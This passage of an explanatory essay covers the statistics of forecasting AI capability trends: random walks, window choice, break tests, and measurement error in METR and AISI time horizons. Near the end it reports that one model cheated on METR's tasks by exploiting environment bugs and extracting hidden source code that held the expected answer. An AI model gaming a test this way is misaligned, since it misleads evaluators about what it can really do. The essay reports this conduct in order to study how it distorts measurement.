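AI developers don't release one model a year, so a forecaster can't simply count models and call the result $m$. Twelve models in two years are not equivalent to twelve years of cost data. The random walk can handle uneven gaps if its variance grows in proportion to time. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, uses this version to study animal populations, which biologists also count at irregular intervals. With a span of $T$ years and a forecast distance of $\tau$ years, the variance of the forecast error is

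$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{T}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the shocks add in one year. The number of models doesn't appear in it. More models within the same span improve the estimate of $\sigma$, but if $\sigma$ is already known, a hundred models over two years determine the rate of progress no better than ten do. With a fixed trend, they would determine it much better.

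The six time horizons show how much this matters.

| | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 153 days | 151 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 129 to 187 days | 77 days to 12 years |
| 95% prediction interval, 73 days ahead | 2.2 times higher or lower | 3.4 times higher or lower |
| 95% prediction interval, one year ahead | 2.5 times higher or lower | 22 times higher or lower |

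The central estimates are almost identical, but one year ahead the random walk leaves nearly ten times as wide a margin on each side.

A factor of 22 is too pessimistic. About three quarters of the estimated noise comes from two short gaps, the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 and the 36 days between o3 and Claude Opus 4. In those three months, the measured horizon rose from 60 minutes to 121 and then fell to 101. The calculation assumes that both changes were permanent shocks to AI progress and that similar shocks occur all year. More likely, the developers were at different levels and METR's estimates for single models are imprecise. The right factor is probably between those in the two columns, but six values are too few to determine where.

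Hakoyama proposes a noise estimate that allows for errors in the observations and for correlation between neighbouring changes. Whether it works better than the simple estimate depends partly on how much data there is and how large the errors are.

The problem would be smaller if the trend used only one value a year, the longest time horizon reached so far. METR's history, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, would then contain about seven yearly changes, slightly more than the five in Farmer and Lafond's main test. By their formula, a three-year forecast would have a typical error of 2.5 times the yearly noise, before allowing for autocorrelation. But seven changes are very few for estimating that noise, and this approach discards most of the models METR tested.

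Other differences remain even with yearly values. A history of record results can't fall, whereas the formula assumes that shocks are as likely to be negative as positive. The $\theta$ value of 0.63 comes from the costs of other technologies and may not hold for benchmarks. AI progress may also be unusually noisy. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest were generally also the most volatile. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, with yearly noise as large as its average yearly progress. METR's time horizon has been doubling in about half that time.

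### Ratio rules

Forecasters often use a simple ratio of history to forecast length. The futurist Paul Saffo's version, according to Long Now's *six rules for effective forecasting*, is to look back twice as far as you look forward. A reader asked the statistics blog Freakonometrics whether such a rule, 20 years of data for a 10-year forecast, had any theoretical basis. The blog tried several datasets and models and found no such basis, because the forecast uncertainty depended on both the series and the model.

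Farmer and Lafond's formula partly justifies the two-to-one rule. When the history is twice as long as the forecast distance, error in the estimated rate accounts for a third of the expected squared error. Leaving aside uncertainty in the noise estimate, even an infinitely long history would reduce the typical error by only 18%, so extending the history beyond roughly this ratio doesn't help much.

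A forecast's accuracy depends on the yearly noise as well as on the lengths of the history and the forecast. For a 10-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, the typical error is 4.1 times the yearly noise. The forecast is then typically off by a factor of 1.2 when the noise is 0.05, as for several of the chemicals, and by a factor of 3.7 when it is 0.32, as for hard drives. A user who can tolerate a factor-of-two error could use only the chemical forecast, even though both forecasts cover 10 years and use the same length of history.

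Ecologists have discussed a much stricter ratio. According to Hakoyama, Fieberg and Ellner concluded in 2000 that forecasts of extinction risk are reliable for only 10–20% as long as the monitoring period, so a century-long forecast would need at least five centuries of data. In *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?* (2026), Hakoyama found that no fixed ratio holds. If the true probability of extinction is very low or very high, a time series only 10–20% as long as the forecast period can be enough. For example, a population far above the danger level will probably stay there even if its growth rate is quite uncertain.

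The same is true of yes-or-no questions about benchmarks. We can't tell from the random walk fitted to the six time horizons whether the horizon one year after the last model will be ten hours or a hundred. But it gives only about a 1% chance that the horizon will exceed 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. So a history too short for a useful numerical forecast can still support confident answers to some questions, if the model of progress fitted to it is right.

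### How long a trend may be expected to last

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the underlying rate of progress stays the same. Scott Alexander considers when that rate might change in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a reply to people who expect AI progress to level off soon. For a trend whose causes are entirely unknown, he recommends using Lindy's Law and expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

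The reasoning is that the present is unlikely to be right at the end of a trend's life. If it is equally likely to be at any point in that life, and the trend has already lasted $T$ years, then

$$P(\text{the trend lasts more than } s \text{ further years}) = \frac{T}{T+s}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes $T$ seven years. The formula then gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. Seven years is therefore the median, although Alexander calls it the average. The average is infinite because a small share of trends would last extremely long.

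By the same formula, a forecaster who follows the two-to-one rule accepts a one-in-three chance that the trend will change before the forecast date. For a 90% chance that it won't, the forecast can extend at most a ninth of the length of the history. Even if the trend lasts, the forecast may be imprecise. For a forecast seven years ahead based on seven past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of 4.6 times the yearly noise.

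Alexander offers the rule only for cases of "true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is the best way to predict when a trend will end. The rule's assumption that the trend is observed at a random moment is also doubtful, since people may be more likely to ask how long a trend will last when they already see signs of change.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what date to measure $T$ from. Alexander measures from the last time the trend changed shape, and AI progress may have changed pace since 2019. If the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 counts as a change, $T$ is about two years, and the chance of another change within two years rises from 22% to 50%. If the faster growth that METR reported at Anthropic from October 2025 also counts, $T$ is about one year and the chance is about 67%.

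## Choosing which stretch of the history to fit when the pace changes

If AI progress changed pace in 2024, a forecaster has to decide whether to keep the older results in the fit. Keeping them gives a precise rate, but that rate may average the old pace and the new one. Dropping them gives a more current rate with a wider interval, because the estimate uses fewer models over a shorter span.

### METR's doubling times by window

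METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three windows that start in different years and end in late 2025. The growth factors in the table are calculated from these doubling times.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) | 48 times (23 to 113) |
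| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 300 times |

The choice of window matters little for a forecast of a few months, but a lot for a forecast of a year or more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the three rates give 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, above all three. For a year after Claude Opus 4.5's release, the rates give 19, 37 and 93 hours, and after two years the longest forecast is 23 times the shortest.

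At least one forecaster soon doubted the slow rate. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, notes that the 2019–2025 rate implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author already considered their own forecasts from a month earlier much too conservative.

But the fast rate has weak support, and METR gives no interval for it. On METR's older set of tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 widened the interval from 162–223 days to 129–211, and a 2024 start leaves even fewer models. Kwa and colleagues' early hint of a faster pace in 2024 rested on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post treats the faster rate as the current one but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, takes up a sizeable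 share of spending on computing power. If that is right, the 2024 window describes the current pace well but is a poor guide to the next two years.

The two longer windows have been fairly stable. Dror Poleg's site Old/New, which charts METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the full history and 129 days since 2023, including models up to April 2026. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar gap between windows when it applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks. The doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

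### How much an old pace distorts the fit

When results are evenly spaced, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the paces within the window, and the middle of the window counts most. Suppose the pace changed once, a fraction $f$ of the way through. The weight on the old pace is then approximately

$$w = 3f^2 - 2f^3$$

If a quarter of the window lies before the change, the old pace gets only 16% of the weight, so starting slightly too early does little harm. If nine tenths of the window lies before the change, the old pace gets 97%, so a fit to a long window barely responds to a recent change.

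Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, the results scatter by 0.34 doublings, and the pace rose from 2 to 3 doublings a year exactly two years ago. On average, a four-year window gives a slope of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.07, and a two-year window gives a slope of 3 with a standard error of 0.18. The longer window looks more than twice as precise, but its slope is too low by half a doubling a year. Its line also ends about half a doubling below the true trend and falls another half behind over the next year, so its forecast for one year ahead is about half what it should be.

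When the change in pace is smaller, it can be better to keep the older data and fit the longer window. In this example, if the pace had risen by less than about a third of a doubling a year, the four-year window would have estimated the current pace more accurately on average, because the extra noise in the two-year estimate would have outweighed the distortion from the older data.

### Testing for a break

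A break is a date at which the rate of progress changes. The usual test compares a straight line with two lines that meet at the break:

$$y = a + bx + c\,\max(0,\, x - x^*) + e$$

The slope is $b$ before the date $x^*$ and $b + c$ after it. The forecaster tries every plausible date and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. The resulting two-slope line always fits at least as well as a straight line, so a comparison between them needs a penalty for the two extra parameters, $c$ and $x^*$.

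The AICc, used earlier to compare a line with a parabola, can supply the penalty. With eight data points, the break is worth including only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by at least 97%. The required cut falls to 60% with 12 points and 29% with 20.

Searching over dates also makes false alarms more likely. Testing one date chosen in advance at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing five unrelated dates and keeping the best raises this to 23%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so a real search raises the rate less than testing unrelated dates would, but the ordinary p-value for the best date is still too small. Counting the date as one more parameter only roughly corrects for this.

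Simulation gives a better correction. The forecaster generates thousands of artificial histories from a single straight line, using the real release dates and amount of scatter, and runs the full search for a break on each. If the best break improves the fit more in the real data than in 95% of the artificial histories, chance is an unlikely explanation. A curve that steepens gradually could also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that the pace changed suddenly.

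### The ECI's acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues had searched for a break in an earlier version of the ECI and also placed it in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their original scale, or 1.95 times. Both ECI results come from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so they don't independently confirm each other.

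Epoch AI's table of scores, which runs to December 2025, is detailed enough for a rough check. From December 2021 onwards, 17 of its models set a new record when released, counting only the best when two came out on the same day. The fits below use two lines that meet at 1 April 2024, first for all 17 models and then without the three oldest (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG).

| | From December 2021 | From March 2022 |
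|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 17 | 14 |
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Cut in squared residuals | 41% | 85% |
| Cut the AICc requires | 36% | 48% |

With all 17 models, the estimated acceleration is close to Epoch AI's 90%, but the break improves the fit barely enough to justify its extra parameters. Without the three oldest models, the evidence for a break is very strong and the acceleration looks far larger. Those three models have very uncertain scores. Epoch AI's interval for Gopher, for example, runs from 82 to 110. Only three of the 17 models came out between February 2022 and the break, so there is little other data for estimating the earlier pace.

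The date of the break is also uncertain, since moving it to October 2023 or October 2024 increases the typical residual in the 17-model fit by only about a tenth. The date matters for explaining the acceleration, which Epoch AI says roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A break in April 2024 would have come five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, whereas a break in October 2024 would have come just after.

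The pace after the break matters most for a forecast, and it hardly depends on any of this. A separate line through the 11 record-setting models released after 1 April 2024 rises by 15.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.8 to 18.0. That interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because successive records are not independent. Still, a forecaster can be fairly confident about the recent pace while knowing very little about how much faster it is than the old one.

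### How soon a change becomes detectable

A break in 2024 is easier to find with data up to the end of 2025 than to notice as it happens. To study the second problem, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose true capabilities suddenly started to improve faster. They gave the models scores on benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty and estimated the capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, letting the fit choose the date where the lines met, and counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio.

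With a realistic amount of noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

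This speed comes with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated histories with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled. Even if the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. On the real data, the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2.

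### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, substantially revised its estimate of one trend within three months. It measures time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, rather than METR's usual 50%. Human experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates of how long the rest take. Each model can use up to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the units of text that models read and write). Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

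In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used the same figure for the fastest-improving areas it tested. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. The estimated doubling time could have fallen even if progress didn't speed up over that winter, because an estimate that starts in late 2024 leaves out any slower growth before then.

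Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is too early to tell whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Before their release, the 4.7-month estimate had looked robust because leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check can't show whether later models will follow the same trend.

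The number of additional models needed to settle the question depends on how much faster the new trend is. Suppose the old pace of 4.7 months is known exactly, the two new models came out at about the same time, and AISI tests another frontier model every two months. A forecaster fits a line to the two new models and the later ones, then tests whether its slope is compatible with the old pace. The table gives the number of later models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a faster trend at the 5% level.

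| New doubling time | Scatter of 0.34 doublings | Scatter of 0.68 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.35 months | 3 models (6 months) | 5 models (10 months) |
| 3 months | 5 models (10 months) | 8 models (16 months) |

These figures are optimistic because the forecaster would also have to estimate the scatter and the old pace. Until then, it is sensible to publish two forecasts, one assuming a jump followed by the old pace and the other assuming a faster pace. If the new doubling time is three months, the second forecast will be 2.7 times as high as the first after a year.

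Testing more models won't help if the tasks are too easy for them. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore can't estimate how quickly these models' success rates would fall on longer tasks, and their horizons have very large upper error bars. A later model could be twice as capable and get almost the same result, which would look like a slowdown.

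METR's software tasks provide weak outside evidence against a general change of pace. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, and including Claude Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. The evidence is weak because software is a broader field than hacking and one model can't move a trend much.

As of 25 November 2026, AISI had listed no newer cyber doubling time on its blog. In July, AISI used the same tasks to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The tasks can still rank models at that level, but it is unclear whether they can rank stronger ones. Another AISI post that summer reported that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The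 4.7-month figure therefore applies to models limited to 2.5 million tokens, and a new estimate with a higher limit could differ even if the pace of progress had not changed.

### Fixing the window in advance

A forecaster who tries several windows can unintentionally choose the one with the most striking result. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a result whose sign depended on the window. The paper tracks what customers pay to run AI models, adjusted for quality using benchmark scores. It compares the price per token with the price per completed task. The two can change differently because reasoning models use many more tokens.

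Zhu estimated price changes within short overlapping windows and chained them into an index. With seven-month windows, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, while the price per task appeared to rise. The gap between the two rates was 0.98 log points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.95. With 13-month windows, the price per task instead fell faster than the price per token.

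A 13-month window uses up a year of data before it gives its first monthly change. The per-task prices covered 17 months, so only five changes remained. Before choosing a window, Zhu had decided to use the longest one that left at least 12 index points common to both series. This rule gave a seven-month window, and the paper also reported the 13-month result, which contradicted the seven-month one.

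Zhu set the rule first, so readers didn't have to wonder whether the window was picked for its result, but 17 months of data still wasn't enough. Publishing the alternative revealed the weakness. In the September 2026 version of the paper, Zhu calls the size of the gap imprecise and does not treat the 13-month result as evidence, because it rests on so few changes. Two other ways of calculating the seven-month interval gave ranges that include zero. Zhu also logged and disclosed three changes to the preregistered plan.

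The same practice suits a benchmark forecast. Before fitting anything, the forecaster can write down a minimum number of models, a start date, and a reason for that date that doesn't depend on the slope, such as the release of the first reasoning model. The published forecast then also includes the results for an earlier and a later start. For METR's horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5, a forecaster who chose the 2023 window would report 37 hours as the main forecast and 19 and 93 hours as the alternatives.

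## Measurement error in each data point

The fits so far treated each model's result as exact. But a result depends on which tasks were in the test and on how the model's attempts turned out by chance. Measurement error is the difference between a model's result and the one it would get on an unlimited test of the same kind. Its effect on a forecast depends on whether the errors are independent, shared by all the models, or larger for the strongest ones.

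### The size of the test

Suppose a model's true success rate on some kind of problem is $p$, and a test contains $n$ unrelated problems of that kind. The standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true success rate on a 50-problem test is 50%, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or about 7 percentage points. The score will be between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time. If the best score on the test rises by 20 points a year, one standard error equals about four months of progress.

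Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. At a 50% success rate, a test with 200 problems has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and one with 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.6.

The formula gives smaller errors near the ends of the scale, such as 4.2 points for a score of 90% on a 50-problem test. It fails for a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 94% would solve all 50 problems about one time in 20.

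Comparisons between models are more precise if both are tested on the same problems. Suppose one model solves 25 of 50 problems, and a newer one solves the same 25 plus five more. If they had been tested on separate sets of 50 problems, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 9.9 points. With the same problems, it is only 4.2 points, because an easier set would have raised both scores.

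### Repeated attempts and related tasks

Running a model several times on each problem reduces the error, but much less than adding problems does. If $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem and $k$ is the number of attempts, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)}$$

GPT-5's record on METR's two-hour tasks suggests a realistic value for $\rho$. It always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. If it has even odds on each of the rest, $\rho$ is two thirds. Making eight attempts at each of 50 problems instead of one then reduces the standard error from 7.1 points to 6.0, about the same as making one attempt at each of 71 problems. Treating the 400 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too low.

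The same pattern appears across METR's whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of pairs of model and task, the model's attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent given task length and the model's ability, the figure would have been only about 60%.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. If the 50 problems come in ten families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as 23 unrelated problems, so the standard error of a single-attempt score rises to 10.5 points.

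METR allows for both effects with the resampling described earlier, known as a bootstrap. In each round, its program draws 79 task families at random with replacement, so about 37% of the families don't appear. It then resamples the tasks and attempts within the chosen families and refits the model's success curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the model's confidence interval.

The intervals are wide. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on METR's site, one of the original paper's main authors reports having no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

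### Errors that widen a trend and errors that bend it

Independent errors add to the scatter around a trend. If models really differ from the trend by 0.3 doublings and the measurement error is 0.5 doublings, the total scatter is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.58. Halving the measurement error reduces the scatter to 0.39. These errors make the slope less certain, but on average they don't make it too steep or too shallow.

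The measurement errors in METR's horizons are only partly independent because the models took largely the same tasks. This may explain why the six horizons in the worked example scattered around their trend line by only 0.34 doublings, even though an interval of a factor of two in each direction implies a standard error of about half a doubling.

Shared errors have little effect on the slope, but they do shift forecasts of when a model will reach a given horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, considers a systematic error in human task times as large as the typical difference between people. Such an error would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, that would shift the forecast date by about five months.

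Errors that grow towards the upper end of a test are more dangerous because they change the slope of the trend. Suppose the true horizon doubles every six months and researchers test five models, released six months apart. They measure the first three correctly but overstate the fourth by 20% and the fifth by 50%. The fitted doubling time is then 5.2 months, and the forecast for a year after the last model is 67% too high. The problem would be hard to see on a chart, since every model is within 13% of the fitted line.

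Saturation has the opposite effect, making steady progress look like a slowdown. METR's horizon has no maximum, and most of the corrections proposed for its recent values would lower them.

### METR's analysis choices

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much METR's horizons depend on how they are calculated. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Around 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence on the estimates. The bootstrap intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, already include this uncertainty, and the note is mainly about errors they leave out.

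METR corrected a mistake that had made its success curves too shallow. The program that fitted each curve penalised steepness in proportion to its square, $\beta^2$. Such penalties, known as regularisation, can keep a model with many parameters from fitting noise. METR has since made the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, which effectively removes it.

A shallower curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it must cross 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, which completes most of the tasks, and at a shorter one for a weak model. The mistake therefore made progress look faster than it was, and correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

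The logistic shape causes a related problem because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models occasionally fail. Fitting penalizes a failure ten times as heavily when the curve predicted 99.9% success as when it predicted 50%. These large penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which again lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model.

Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Because the horizon can fall when a model's results improve, it is hard to trust an estimate to within a few hours.

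He also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, some using curves that allow for failures on easy tasks and others assuming no particular formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The new estimates generally stayed within METR's intervals, but because they shifted in the same direction for recent models, averaging over more models would not remove the effect.

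The 80% horizon is even less settled. Barry's alternatives raised it by up to 100%. The essay *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are too high by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Even a correction that large would move the essay's timelines by at most about a year, because it shifts the level of the trend.

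### Public and private tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models could have seen them in training. Barry recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this came from RE-Bench, a set of five long tasks in AI research engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to at least 86%.

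Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones, though training on the test would explain such a jump. The model is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, which these tasks resemble. Barry suspects the fall mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change one model's horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 7 and 12 hours equals about three months of progress.

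### Noise in human task times

The human time that METR assigns to each task is an estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four software engineers typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times from these attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

Barry used tasks that several people had completed, and tasks with both an expert estimate and measured times, to estimate the noise. About 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error, so the geometric mean of four successful times should be within a factor of 1.65 of the true length about 80% of the time.

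The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high, just as the highest exam scores partly reflect good luck, so the noise doesn't simply cancel out. A model that completes a task recorded at 20 hours may have done only 12 hours of work. This tends to inflate the strongest models' horizons, which depend most on the longest tasks.

As a first check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons were still above eight hours, so a few tasks with badly overestimated lengths can't explain all the long horizons.

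For a second check, he used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but anyone can add more and see what happens. The method has two steps:

1. Multiply the task times by random factors, refit the horizon, and repeat this 200 times for each of several amounts of added noise. The amount is $\lambda$, measured as a multiple of the noise variance already in the data. At $\lambda = 0$ the data are unchanged, and at $\lambda = 1$ they have twice the original noise variance.
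2. Fit a curve to the results and extend it back to $\lambda = -1$, where the noise would be zero.

Barry's curve was

$$\frac{H(\lambda)}{H(0)} = e^{c\lambda}$$

where $H(\lambda)$ is the horizon with the added noise and $c$ is a constant estimated from the simulations. The noise-free horizon is then $H(0)\,e^{-c}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below METR's figure. In other words, on the fitted curve, doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by 57%, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.57.

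SIMEX itself extrapolates from a range with simulated data into one without any. In individual simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by between 0 and 150%. Overall, Barry judges that the correction for the best models is around 30% but could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

The table brings together his results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
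|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| SIMEX with one steepness shared by all models | 7 h 51 min |
| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

SIMEX hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction bends the trend only at its recent end. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 60-minute horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lengthens the average doubling time from 97 days to 118. Measured from GPT-4 in 2023, the doubling time lengthens from 138 days to 151, so a longer history reduces the effect of the bend but doesn't remove it.

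ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed more, as their intervals widened by 14% and counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves these failures out because, according to the January note, people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

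Barry's corrections and the correction for failed attempts shift METR's recent horizons in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether those horizons are too high or too low overall. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that no one can test for with METR's public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

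### The objection about 14 tasks

In 2025, the best models' time horizons passed through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Critics argued against drawing large conclusions about AI progress from so few tasks. If the 14 tasks are unrelated and a model has a 50% success rate, the standard error of that rate is 13 percentage points, and solving one more task raises the measured rate by 7 points.

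Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted horizon was 59 minutes, even though it succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. The suite had only six tasks between two and four hours, mostly cybersecurity exercises, and the model's failure on all of them lowered the estimate. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks' topics, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

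The main reply is that the trend doesn't depend on these 14 tasks, because it covers six years and researchers have found exponential trends on other sets of tasks too. The horizon doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 and o3, so if o3's value were wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time over that period would change by less than 10%.

This reply doesn't work for the pace within 2025. METR's values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 imply a doubling time of 113 days, but if the second value were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time could be 80 days or 193. METR partly concedes this in its January note. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The objection is therefore serious for a forecast that uses the faster recent rate, though it has little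 force against one that uses the long-run rate.

### The upper limit of METR's suite

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite "nearly saturated". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. If five tasks are unrelated, a 50% success rate measured on them has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

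Claude Mythos Preview reached this limit. METR added it to its tracker in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper bound is far beyond the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the success curve at lengths where METR has no data. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. With an interval this wide, a forecaster can learn very little about the current pace from one more model.

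A different difficulty arose in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

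Evaluators can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Each choice measures something slightly different, and METR got three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored the cheating. More runs would not narrow the gap between the three horizons. METR thinks that the prompts used in testing can also affect how often models cheat, so the same model could have a different error under different prompts.

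In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to assess whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research (METR, 2026). The results can help answer that question, but five tasks are too few to add a comparable point to the old trend.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its much longer tasks help with the shortage, but those with estimated lengths add the larger of the two kinds of noise that Barry measured. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers scored some of the open-ended answers themselves, so differences between raters are another possible source of error.

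### Carrying the errors into a fitted trend

The simplest improvement is to give imprecise results less weight. In a weighted fit, each squared residual is multiplied by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

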